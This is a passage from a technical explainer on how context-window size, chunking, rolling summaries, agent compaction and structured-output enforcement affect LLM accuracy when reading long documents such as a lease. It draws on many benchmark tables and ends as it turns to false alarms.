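| Nothing | 56% | 77% | **84%** | 70% |
| Retention rate of 0.90 | 24% | 50% | **76%** | 70% |
| Retention rate of 0.77 | 11% | 27% | 62% | **70%** |
| Reading accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro in RULER | 57% | 78% | 92% | **94%** |
| Reading accuracy of Mistral 7B in RULER | 56% | **74%** | 72% | 14% |

A retention rate of 0.77 roughly fitted the repeated compaction of project decisions described in the previous section. At that rate, the single prompt works better than chunks with summaries. Four chunks match it at a rate of about 0.85. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed almost as well with 128,000 tokens as with 4,000, so it should get the whole file. Mistral 7B performed so poorly beyond 8,000 tokens that 15 short chunks suit it slightly better than four long ones.

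The calculation probably overstates the score of the 32,768-token window, because it assumes the same retention rate at every size. With a 600-token summary limit, each call with that window compresses its input about 53-fold, compared with 5-fold for the smallest window. If that lowered the retention rate to 0.85 for the 32,768-token window alone, its score would fall to 70 per cent and the 8,192-token window would be best. A user who enlarges the window should therefore probably raise the summary limit too.

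Tests on recorded agent sessions also show that the best length depends on how well the model reads. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), developers tested their own compaction software by having models answer questions from either the full history or a compacted one. A large model did about as well with a 32,000-token version as with the unlimited history. On coding sessions, the small Qwen 3.5 9B got a net 16 more answers right with compaction than with its own 64,000-token history, but on another set of sessions it got 8 fewer right.

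An even smaller model, LFM2.5 1.2B, answered a net 38 more questions correctly with its history compacted to 16,000 tokens than with the full 32,000. Compacting also beat cutting the history off at 16,000 tokens, by 21 answers, so the shorter prompt alone explains a little under half of the gain. The rest came from what the compacted version kept. The model wrote a usable summary in only 13 of 62 attempts, and otherwise the software used a simple outline.

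### Answers that depend on several chunks

The worked example follows one fact at a time. It leaves out answers that need facts from different chunks, such as the definition of "the Term" and the clause that lets the landlord shorten it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, include this cost in a formula for chunk-and-merge. They define a system's fidelity as its score divided by the score of a perfect answer, and write it as a product:

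fidelity = task term × merging term × model term

The task term is the fidelity the system would have with perfect notes on every chunk and a perfect merger. It drops below 1 when notes of the allowed format and length cannot hold something the answer needs. The merging term is the real merger's score on perfect notes divided by the perfect merger's score on the same notes. The model term is the real merger's score on real notes divided by its score on perfect notes. The three terms multiply, so values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 would give the system 68 per cent of the perfect score.

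The product is true by construction because the intermediate scores cancel. Measuring the terms separately would require perfect notes, which nobody has, so Xu and colleagues vary the chunk size and infer from the results which term matters most.

#### The claim that chunking eventually wins

Their main theoretical result says that, beyond some length, chunking with a weak model beats a single prompt to a strong one. The proof works with the loss, defined as minus the logarithm of fidelity, because losses add up where fidelities multiply. It has three steps:

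1. The chunked system cuts a text of length T into pieces of fixed size, so the number of pieces grows in proportion to T.
2. If each piece, with its share of the merging, adds at most a fixed amount of loss, the total loss grows at most in proportion to T.
3. If the strong model's loss grows faster than in proportion to T, it must eventually overtake the chunked system's loss.

The third step assumes most of the conclusion, and the paper's measurements support it only for some models. When the input doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy at looking up a value in a list fell from 91 to 15 per cent, a 20-fold increase in loss. GPT-4o made no mistakes on this task at any length up to 128,000 tokens. On the harder task of finding the second smallest number in a list, the same doubling reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 54 to 33 per cent. Its loss rose about 1.8-fold, slightly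 less than the input length did.

Chunking's eventual advantage may also mean little in practice. When loss grows in proportion to length, fidelity shrinks exponentially. If every chunk added a loss of 0.02, a system with 50 chunks would keep 37 per cent of the perfect score, and one with 200 would keep 2 per cent. The proof shows that chunking gets worse more slowly than one long prompt, but both methods could be useless by the time chunking takes the lead.

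#### Six tasks

Xu and colleagues then tested chunking on inputs of 128,000 tokens. A planning model wrote the instructions for the chunk calls and the merging call. These are Llama 3.1 70B's scores out of 100, with the single-prompt score in the second column:

| Task | One prompt | 1,000-token chunks | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 15 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 91 |
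| Ranking numbers | 9 | 47 | 50 | 57 | 39 |
| Open questions on a text | 56 | 44 | 55 | 63 | 41 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 23 | 15 | 46 | 26 | 31 |
| Summarising | 19 | 16 | 23 | 24 | 21 |
| Naming a hidden character | 18 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 17 |

Chunking helped greatly on the first two tasks, where each chunk could contribute independently. It also let weaker models outperform a stronger one. With their best chunk sizes, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini ranked numbers correctly 57 and 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for GPT-4o with a single prompt.

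The results for questions and summaries are weaker. Llama did better on open questions only with chunks of 16,000 tokens. On multiple-choice questions, its score rose and fell irregularly as the chunks doubled in size, which suggests that chance plays a large part. GPT-4o mini gained more on both kinds of question, rising from 23 to 42 on open questions and from 31 to 48 on multiple choice, but its summaries barely improved. Picking the best chunk size after seeing the scores also makes chunking look better than it would in practice.

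Chunking failed on the last task, which gives the model a script with one character's name hidden and asks who it is. The clues lie in exchanges between characters across the whole script, so no single chunk contains enough of them. Llama's score rose steadily with chunk size but never passed its poor single-prompt score of 18. The lease question is like finding a value in a list if the break clause is self-contained, but closer to identifying the hidden character if the clause relies on definitions elsewhere.

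*ChunkRank* (2026) gives a cleaner example of the harm from separating evidence. It compared one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method that queried each chunk and kept the first answer it got. The two methods scored about the same on questions that a single passage could answer, 35 against 36 on one set and 57 against 59 on another. On questions that required combining passages, the single call scored 55.1 and the chunked method 34.6. The documents in that last test averaged only 1,300 tokens, so there was no long prompt to avoid, and deliberately cutting them into 256-token pieces could only lower the score.

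#### Better instructions and a cheap way to choose

Some of the loss comes from giving the chunk calls the wrong instructions. Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number, and one chunk contains 3, 8 and 9 while another contains 5 and 7. If each call returns the second smallest number in its own chunk, the merging call receives only 8 and 7, so it can't find the right answer, 5. The planner in Xu and colleagues' system instead prompts each call to return its two smallest numbers, which gives the merging call 3, 8, 5 and 7. For the lease, each chunk call should likewise return every clause that affects when the lease ends, with its conditions, and the merging call should draw the conclusion.

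Neighbouring chunks are often made to overlap so that evidence isn't split between them. With 1,000 tokens of overlap, Llama's score on open questions fell from 63 to 54 with 16,000-token chunks and from 55 to 53 with 4,000-token ones. The hidden-character scores didn't change. Overlap can keep a clause whole at a chunk boundary, but it can't bring together evidence from distant pages, such as pages 2 and 40.

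Testing each chunk size on five documents identified the best size from the full test in four of six cases and came close in the other two. Testing on only three documents often led to a worse choice. A team with a stack of similar leases could choose a chunk size this way if it had correct answers for a few of them.

### Window size inside a rolling summary

Xu and colleagues merged separate notes, so their results are only weak evidence of how a rolling summary responds to a larger window. *LLM-as-RNN* (Lu, Tamo and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, though on forecasting. The name refers to recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries a fixed-size memory from one step to the next. Here the memory is a set of written notes. At each step the model predicts the next closing price of the S&P 500 share index from its notes and five days of prices and headlines. The system then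 gives the model the true price, and the model rewrites its notes to correct whatever caused its error.

Lu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with five window sizes and recorded the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the actual price:

| Window (tokens) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| 512 | 1.564 |
| 1,024 | 1.499 |
| 2,048 | 1.443 |
| 4,096 | 1.287 |
| 8,192 | 1.248 |

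The error fell by 18 per cent between 512 and 4,096 tokens and by a further 3 per cent at 8,192. The same model had an error of 1.499 with no notes and 1.440 with the full history in its prompt. At 512 tokens, its error was therefore higher with notes than without them, and the notes beat the full history only at 4,096 tokens and above.

The paper uses one symbol for both the limit on the notes and the window of each call, so the gain may come from longer notes. If so, a user who enlarged the window but kept a 600-token summary might see little of it.

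The larger problem in applying this to documents is that a model reading a lease, for example, isn't given the right answer after each step. When a judging model's criticism replaced the true share price as feedback, the error rose to 1.545, worse than with no notes. The paper says that the judged version still clearly beats the model without notes, but its own figures for share prices show the reverse. When the task was to predict a patient's next diagnosis, the model was right 55 per cent of the time with true answers as feedback, 31 per cent with a judge and 35 per cent with the full history. So the advantage over the full history depended on getting the true answers.

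### Compaction when the agent can reopen its sources

Belcak and colleagues make the strongest recent case against large windows. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol as agents on six sets of long tasks. One version of each agent kept its whole history. The others replaced the history with a summary whenever it neared a limit, which the team lowered step by step. Across 22 combinations of task and limit, Opus's accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points and GPT's by −3.3 to +4.4. Each model lost more than 2 points in at most five of the 22 combinations.

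The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two of the six sets. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software faults to fix, and FRAMES has 824 questions that each require facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. Qwen 3 Coder Next is an open-weight model.

| Test and model | Full history | Limit of 48,000 | 32,000 | 24,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 |
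| SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| FRAMES, Opus 4.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| FRAMES, GPT 5.6 Sol | 90.2 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3 Coder Next | 53.0 | 49.2 | 40.4 | not tested | 3.6 |

These runs were summarised fewer times than the phrase "frequent compaction" suggests. On SWE-bench Verified, the median Opus run was 32,000 tokens long without compaction. With a limit of 48,000 tokens, at least half of the runs finished without a summary. Even at 16,000, the median was one summary for Opus and two for GPT. A retention rate of 0.9 does little damage over one or two rounds. On FRAMES, the test closest to answering questions about documents, both models lost accuracy at every limit, though never more than 3.7 points.

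Qwen's collapse at 16,000 tokens had a different cause. Its actions were so wordy that it had little room to make progress between summaries. The other four open-weight models also did worse on SWE-bench at that limit than with their full history, but with smaller losses of between 3.6 and 13.4 points.

In a more demanding test, Belcak and colleagues made the agent rewrite its notes after every action, which amounts to a rolling summary with a very large number of rounds. Little was lost. Opus matched its full-history score on SWE-bench Verified, 70.2 against 70.0, and GPT's score fell from 84.4 to 82.4. The content of the notes helps explain why. They had to include a near-verbatim copy of the task, the current plan, the conditions for finishing, and pointers to the files that matter. The program code remains on disk, where the agent can reread it, so the notes need to record only what to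 do next and where to look.

#### Why this fits with lossy summaries

In the web-address test in the previous section, the model had to answer from the summary alone. Belcak and colleagues agree that a model is bound to fail such a task. Their example is an agent that records a long series of coin tosses and later has to report one particular toss. A summary limited to a fixed length must eventually lose some of the tosses. If the program also saves every message in a file that the agent can search, the agent can look up the toss. Unlike the summary, the search happens after the question arrives, and it returns the original words.

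#### Selective reading against the full input

Belcak and colleagues applied the same idea to long documents. They saved each document as a file, and the agent searched it for words and opened passages of at most 8,000 characters. The agent could also compact its history, but most runs on these tests never needed to. The scores below are for a limit of 16,000 tokens, except on Needle in a Haystack, where the limit was 48,000.

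| Test | Opus, full input | Opus, selective reading | GPT, full input | GPT, selective reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (varied long documents) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases, papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
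| Counting-Stars (finding 32 marked numbers) | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Selective reading matched or beat the full input in every comparison but one, where it scored 0.4 points lower. The biggest gains are the least informative because Opus 4.5 has a 200,000-token window and could not have read the RULER inputs, which were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, in full. Some inputs in Needle in a Haystack and BABILong were also too long for it.

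AA-LCR is a fairer comparison, because its inputs average about 100,000 tokens, the size of the lease file. Opus gained 19 points there and GPT gained 1. Part of the gains may come from extra reasoning. On LOONG, Opus wrote roughly 200 tokens per question when it had the full input and about 4,200 when it searched. Letting the model reason at the same length with the full input would have separated the effect of a short prompt from the effect of more reasoning.

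Selective reading also depends on searching for the right words. A search of the lease for "early termination" would miss a clause about "determination of the Term". The agent in these tests could run a command that suggested other search terms, and could search again after a failure. A program that searches only once does much worse. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a single round of search cut Llama's score on open questions from 56 to between 14 and 38, depending on the search method.

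*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a more flexible version of the same design. The prompt stays outside the model as a long string, and the model writes code to search it, split it and pass pieces to further model calls. The model receives the result of each step and can correct its approach, which it cannot do with a fixed sequence of chunks.

#### Whether the agent goes back

Access to a source helps only if the agent reopens it. *CliffCompaction* (2026) counted how often Kimi K2.7 reread files on SWE-bench Verified with a 16,000-token limit. Without compaction, it reread files about 11 times per task. Three methods that deleted old material, leaving a visible gap, added 3.8 to 5 rereadings per task. A written summary added only 1.3 steps of any kind. The paper's explanation is that the agent accepts a plausible paraphrase and doesn't return to the original. When the source is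 still available, a visible gap may therefore be safer than a fluent summary.

Agents can also go back too often. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that analyse data, and found that most models kept 92 to 100 per cent of their computed values each time their notes were rewritten. But agents that tend to stop early scored 8 points lower with compaction on short tasks, where there was little to compress. They did relatively better on the longest tasks. Some agents also repeatedly checked values that were still in their notes. In one system, 42 per cent of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 or more calls with compaction, and none did without it.

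Costs rose 1.2- to 1.8-fold in that study because every step needed an extra call to rewrite the notes. Belcak and colleagues report savings of 2.2- to 8.8-fold on long tasks, but they base those figures on what a provider might charge for a short window. At actual list prices, compaction made Opus cheaper to run on SWE-bench Verified and GPT 5.6 Sol slightly more expensive.

### Searches that end too early

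In one setting, long searches, summaries help because they discard some of the history. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models that answered hard questions by searching the web or a fixed collection of pages. As the history grew, the models increasingly gave up, or gave a wrong answer while admitting that they were unsure, long before the context window was full. This happened even on questions that the same model usually answered correctly in other attempts.

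Models seem to stop early because of the failed searches recorded in their history. Among histories of similar length, they stopped early more often when more of the steps had made no progress. Telling them to keep going barely helped. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, the share of Qwen3.5 runs that gave up or ended in an unsure wrong answer fell from 53.4 to 53.0 per cent.

Summarising the history whenever it reached a set length had a much bigger effect on Qwen3.5's results on 100 BrowseComp questions, averaged over five runs. The remaining runs ended in confident wrong answers.

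| History | Correct | Gave up or unsure and wrong | Ran out of turns or room | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 21.7 |
| Summarised at 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 41.7 |
| Summarised at 48,000 tokens | 45.2% | 7.2% | 26.4% | 50.6 |
| Summarised at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |

Almost all the improvement in accuracy came with the first summary threshold. Lowering the threshold further stopped the model from giving up but left more searches unfinished. The differences in accuracy between the three thresholds were within the variation between runs. Xia and colleagues conclude that summaries work here by making the model search for longer.

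Xia and colleagues tested whether the same effort without summaries would do as well. They ran the ordinary agent up to eight times per question, discarded the runs that ended in doubt and took a majority vote. On the benchmark where models gave up least, this matched or beat the best method of shortening the history for the same number of tool calls. On the other two benchmarks, shortening the history still did better.

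The best method also depended on the model. Qwen3.5 scored 54 per cent on BrowseComp when it handed parts of the search to sub-agents, which return only their conclusions. GLM-4.7 scored 44 per cent that way and 49 per cent with ordinary summaries. These results don't make a summary of the lease more reliable, because reading a document once doesn't build up a record of failures. They would matter more for an agent searching hundreds of lease files for one clause.

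### Summaries as filters

A summary can also remove distracting material before the model decides. In *Efficient Solutions For An Intriguing Failure of LLMs*, Hosseini, Castro and colleagues (2024) asked five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, to rate game reviews and sort news articles by topic. A program copied seven sentences unchanged from each text, so rewording could not introduce errors.

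On the reviews, which averaged only 2,120 tokens, the models chose the right rating 36 per cent of the time when given the full text, 54 per cent when given seven varied sentences, and 50 per cent when given seven random sentences. On two sets of news articles, random sentences also did better than the full text, by about 2 to 4 points.

Random sentences worked too, so careful selection explains little of the gain. These texts were also far shorter than the lengths at which most models begin to fail on RULER. One likely reason random sentences worked is that a review expresses its verdict throughout, so almost any seven sentences reveal it and the rest mostly adds distraction. The lease question is different because seven random sentences out of several thousand would almost certainly miss the early-termination clause.

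*ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) uses summaries to filter background information for fact-checkers. The task is to decide whether a statement makes a claim that can be checked against evidence. The system searches Wikipedia for the people, places and organisations named in the statement, has a model condense the extracts into about 150 words, and passes that summary to a second model with the statement. For example, a joke about cartoon characters inventing a vaccine is easier to recognise with a note on who the characters are.

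Raw extracts added as background could raise or lower accuracy. On tweets about Covid-19, they raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Mistral 7B by 11 points but lowered that of Llama 3 8B, prompted with a few worked examples, by 7.2 points. Summarising the extracts with GPT-4o recovered 4.4 of those 7.2 points, though Llama still scored lower than it did with no background. Across all twelve combinations of model, dataset and training method, GPT-4o's summaries gave higher accuracy than the raw extracts in eight and lower in four.

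Summaries can also change which mistakes a model makes. On the 251 test tweets, background summaries cut the number of checkable claims that Llama missed from 23 to 7, but raised the number of uncheckable statements it wrongly flagged from 71 to 86. It made only one fewer error in total, so overall accuracy barely changed even though Llama had become much more likely to label a statement checkable.

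Li and colleagues also asked three people to rate summaries for 40 of the tweets, one by GPT-4o and one by Mistral for each tweet, on a scale from 1 to 3. GPT-4o's summaries scored 2.93 for relevance but 1.62 for how much they helped the raters decide. A summary can stay on topic and still leave out the detail that settles the question, even when the summarising model is given the statement, as it was here.

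## How stable the output format is

Splitting a lease file into chunks also multiplies the number of replies that a program has to read. The program needs each reply in a fixed format, often JSON, which puts labelled values between braces. For the lease question, each reply might need a field called "early_termination", which must hold yes or no, and another for the clause number. A format failure is a reply that the program can't read, whether or not its answer is right.

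Many of these failures are trivial. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) had small models turn doctors' notes into JSON, and a very common fault was a stray formatting tag around otherwise correct output. Some models added helpful remarks, and one left out several commas. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents whose history keeps growing, describes an agent that saved its results under new column names although it had been instructed to keep the old ones. A reply can also omit the label, for instance by discussing the break clause at length without answering yes or no.

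### Unreadable or wrong

Suppose a model answers 100 lease questions, 10 of its replies are unreadable, and 81 of the other 90 are right. The model scores 81 per cent if unreadable replies count as wrong, and 90 per cent if they are left out, as in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025). Counting them as wrong can make a formatting problem look like poor reading, while leaving them out hides failures that a user would have to deal with.

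Results can depend heavily on how invalid replies are scored. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 families on filling in JSON forms from 35 PDF documents. Only 107 of the 210 replies were valid. The models got 72.9 per cent of fields right in the valid replies, but only 4.6 per cent across all replies when every field of an invalid reply counted as wrong. Ferguson and colleagues warn that the valid replies came mostly from the easier documents, so fixing the format would not bring the rest up to 73 per cent.

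### Fewer calls, fewer failures

If each call returns a valid reply with probability p, and the calls are independent, all n calls are valid with probability pⁿ. For the lease file this gives:

| Window (tokens) | Calls | All valid, p = 0.99 | With one retry | All valid, p = 0.95 | With one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 39 | 68% | 99.6% | 14% | 91% |
| 8,192 | 15 | 86% | 99.9% | 46% | 96% |
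| 32,768 | 4 | 96% | over 99.9% | 81% | 99% |
| 128,000 | 1 | 99% | over 99.9% | 95% | 99.8% |

A larger window makes the output format much more stable, but retrying failed calls helps more and adds little compute. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.99, a call with one retry fails about once in 10,000 calls.

That assumes the second attempt is independent of the first. At a temperature of zero the model will mostly repeat its first answer, and every attempt may fail on a chunk with a badly scanned table. The program also has to detect the failure, and it will catch a missing brace but not a correctly formatted reply with the wrong clause number.

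The 68 per cent applies only if a program has to parse every reply. In a rolling summary, the program can paste each intermediate reply into the next prompt as plain text, so only the last reply needs a strict format. However, nothing checks the intermediate replies.

### Summaries that change shape

A model tends to continue patterns in its prompt, so if one rolling summary is a list of clauses with page numbers, the next will probably be a list too. Once a call merges the list into a paragraph and drops the page numbers, later calls have only that paragraph to imitate and can't recover the numbers. Repeating a template in every call's instructions should limit this drift.

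Length also varies, even when the prompt stays the same. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models each summarise the same input ten times with the same prompt. They measured the spread in length as the standard deviation divided by the mean. They also converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the ten were, where 1 is identical.

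| Model | Spread at 4,000 tokens of input | At 32,000 | At 96,000 | Similarity at 4,000 | At 96,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 25% | 27% | 43% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20% | 71% | 69% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 49% | 85% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 48% | 172% | 0.73 | 0.49 |

Both measures got worse with longer inputs, but not steadily. Llama 3.3 70B's spread fell back to 26 per cent at 64,000 tokens, then jumped to 172 per cent. A spread that large among ten summaries means one or two were many times longer than the rest. A larger window therefore means fewer but less predictable summaries. Cim and colleagues tested single calls, so their figures don't measure how much the format drifts over a chain of summaries.

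The lease example reserves 600 tokens for the incoming summary. If summaries average 600 tokens, about half will be too long. If their lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, about one of the 38 summaries will be too long. A hard limit on the reply would keep every summary within the reserve, but it would cut off the end of the longer ones, where a running list has its newest clauses.

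The wording of a prompt can evidently change a summary's length a good deal, but it doesn't reliably produce a particular length. When the input grew from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens, the average summary grew only from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000. Cim and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore instructions about length, but their figures for gpt-oss-120B suggest that this is too strong. Given 96,000 tokens of text from one test, the model wrote about 760 tokens when asked for a concise summary and about 4,000 when asked for a very detailed one.

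### Instructions lost in a long prompt

A single long prompt avoids the chain of summaries, but the model may then fail to follow the instructions. *LongNovel* (2026) tested this with extracts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens from novels, each paired with a summary. The model had to rate each summary's consistency with the text from 0 to 5, where a score below 3 meant that the summary contained invented or altered details. Half of the summaries contained such details.

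The results below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries the model caught and the share of sound summaries it passed. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 7.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the task | 71.5 | 54.2 | 21.0 | 31.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 50.5 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
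| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

Llama scored far below chance because a reply without a valid score counted as wrong. The scoring program was lenient about layout, and the researchers read every reply in which it found no score. In all of them, Llama had either repeated itself or written a new summary of the novel instead of judging the one it was given. Neither model was useful at 64,000 or 100,000 tokens, but GLM-4's problem was not format, since it gave valid scores and passed every summary, good or bad.

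Llama doesn't collapse on every task at 32,000 tokens. In an older test, *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2024), the same model summarised Chinese novels, and its scores fell only from 15.6 to 14.3 between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Summarising is the obvious thing to do with a novel, so the model may have done it by default when it was no longer following the instruction.

#### Before or after the text

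Wei and colleagues also compared prompts with the instruction before the novel and after it. The scores are ROUGE-L, where higher means closer to a reference summary. The Llama model in this table is the base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Instruction | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | Before | 7.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
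| Qwen1.5 7B | After | 16.5 | 14.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2 72B Instruct | Before | 18.5 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2 72B Instruct | After | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

Neither position for the instruction, before or after the text, was generally better. Qwen1.5 often copied passages from the novel or repeated itself when the instruction came first, while Llama sometimes produced nothing meaningful when it came last. Qwen2 did better with the instruction first until the text was four times longer than its 32,000-token window. The position hardly mattered for the commercial models of the time. It also made little difference to Qwen1.5 after fine-tuning on summaries, with scores of 18.4 and 18.1 for the two positions at 16,000 tokens.

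Putting the format instruction at both the start and end of the prompt avoids having to choose between them. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested a version of this on three models, with rules such as writing in capitals or ending on a set phrase. Asking the models to summarise a news article as well lowered the share of replies that followed the rule by 2 to 10 percentage points. When the prompt stated the rule under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder, 98 to 100 per cent of replies followed it.

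The reminder's effect is probably smaller than that. The first kind of prompt asked for a piece of writing as well as the article summary, and the version with the reminder left out the piece of writing, so the models had less to do. The articles were also short compared with a lease file. Still, a closing reminder adds only a dozen tokens, and repeating the task at the end of the prompt also helped in the arithmetic tests described earlier.

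#### Long replies

Ferguson and colleagues' results suggest that the length of the reply affects format more than the length of the prompt. Their longest documents were credit agreements averaging 137 pages, but each form had only 13 fields and took about 900 tokens to fill in. GPT-5 returned valid JSON for all ten agreements. No model returned a valid reply for the annual and quarterly company reports, which averaged 60 pages but needed 369 fields and about 24,000 tokens. Claude's failures on the credit agreements occurred because Anthropic's software rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages, not because of format errors.

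*templar* (2026), a study of radiology reports, also found that 28.1 per cent of 409 replies from locally run models failed to parse, mostly because they broke off before the end. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that the share of replies with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points when the procedure the model had to follow grew from 5 steps to 95.

Asking for a yes or no and a clause number in a single long prompt should therefore be fairly safe, at least with a strong model. It would be much riskier to request every clause of the lease in one JSON reply, so it makes sense to split that work into several calls.

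### Constrained decoding

Software can also prevent the model from breaking the format, using a method called constrained decoding. A schema formally describes the permitted output. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software sets the probability of each token that would violate the schema to zero, then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the schema allows only yes or no after the label "early_termination", and the model gives yes a probability of 0.3, no 0.2, and words that would begin a sentence, such as "The", 0.5. The software removes the sentence openings and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.5, so yes rises to 0.6 and no to 0.4. This makes the reply fit the field but adds no information about the lease.

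Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this can't reduce accuracy under certain conditions. If P is the probability that the model writes the correct answer unaided, then under the constraint it is

P / Z

where Z multiplies together, for each step of the correct answer, the share of probability on permitted tokens. Z is never more than 1, so the probability can only stay the same or rise. The proof requires that the schema permits the correct answer and that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same.

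In their tests on eleven open models, constrained replies consistently matched or beat unconstrained ones under these conditions. The largest gains, up to 17.4 per cent, came from schemas that also specified a property of the answer, such as having exactly four letters.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found the opposite with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Across a set of simple puzzles, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5 to 100 per cent but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7 to 11 per cent. In a calendar task, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 always wrote valid JSON, with or without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share of correct bookings from 91.5 to 48 per cent. Nearly all the extra errors were wrong meeting lengths, such as 180 minutes instead of 30, which a calendar program would accept without raising an error.

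Nguyen and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the enforced schema permits every correct answer the model would have written on its own. So something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt, or a rule about spacing or field order that the validity check ignored. The proof is of little help to users whose software applies such rules without their knowledge. This suggests comparing a few dozen answers with and without enforcement before relying on it.

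Much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from asking for a format at all. In *The Format Tax* (2026), six open models answered 61.5 per cent of reasoning questions correctly in free text and 57.3 per cent when the prompt asked for a format, even though correct answers in the wrong format still counted. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy slightly further, to 55.7 per cent, but raised the share of valid replies from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. Demanding formats lower accuracy more. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini lost 9 points on hard mathematics when it only had to return valid JSON, which could be chance, and 26 points when the prompt contained a long schema.

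#### Where the guarantee ends

Constrained decoding can't make a model finish its reply. JSON allows blank lines, and *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a model that sometimes wrote them until it reached the output limit. Providers also reject schemas that are too complex. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their experiment with the providers' own enforced modes, valid replies fell from 51 to 37 per cent. This was partly because all three providers rejected a CV schema that had worked 62 per cent of the time as an ordinary instruction.

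Output in the correct format can still contain wrong values. Nearly all the models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) could produce valid JSON, but the best filled in only 83 per cent of values correctly from text. The schema can also cause errors. If it allows only yes or no, a model has to pick one even when a lease is unclear, so the schema should also allow "unclear".

#### Answer first, format afterwards

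Letting a model write freely before imposing the format avoids much of the loss in performance. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) had models write an unconstrained draft and then a constrained answer based on it. Compared with enforcing the format from the start, this raised the share of replies to school mathematics problems that were both correct and valid from 15 to 39 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 49 to 74 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

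For the lease file, the first call would read the text and answer in prose, quoting the clause. A second call would receive only that answer and copy it into the required fields under a schema. Its prompt would be a few hundred tokens long, so the model would be very unlikely to miss the format instruction, and retrying the second call would not require reading the lease again.

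## False alarms in long prompts

A model asked to find the early-termination clause in a lease can return valid JSON with a clause number even when the lease has no such clause. Many tests of long prompts can't detect this error because every input contains the target. When someone searches a large archive for a rare clause, false alarms often determine whether the results are usable.

The effect of a longer prompt on false alarms seems to depend on what the added text contains. Text that resembles the target can make a model answer yes too often, while neutral text tends to make it miss real targets. Splitting the text into chunks creates a separate problem, because the model can raise a false alarm on each chunk.

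### Why accuracy hides them

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 leases, of which 100 have an early-termination clause. A model finds 95 of the 100 and has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, so it also flags 198 of the 9,900 leases without one. Only 95 of its 293 reports are correct. If the false alarm rate rises to 5 per cent, precision halves:

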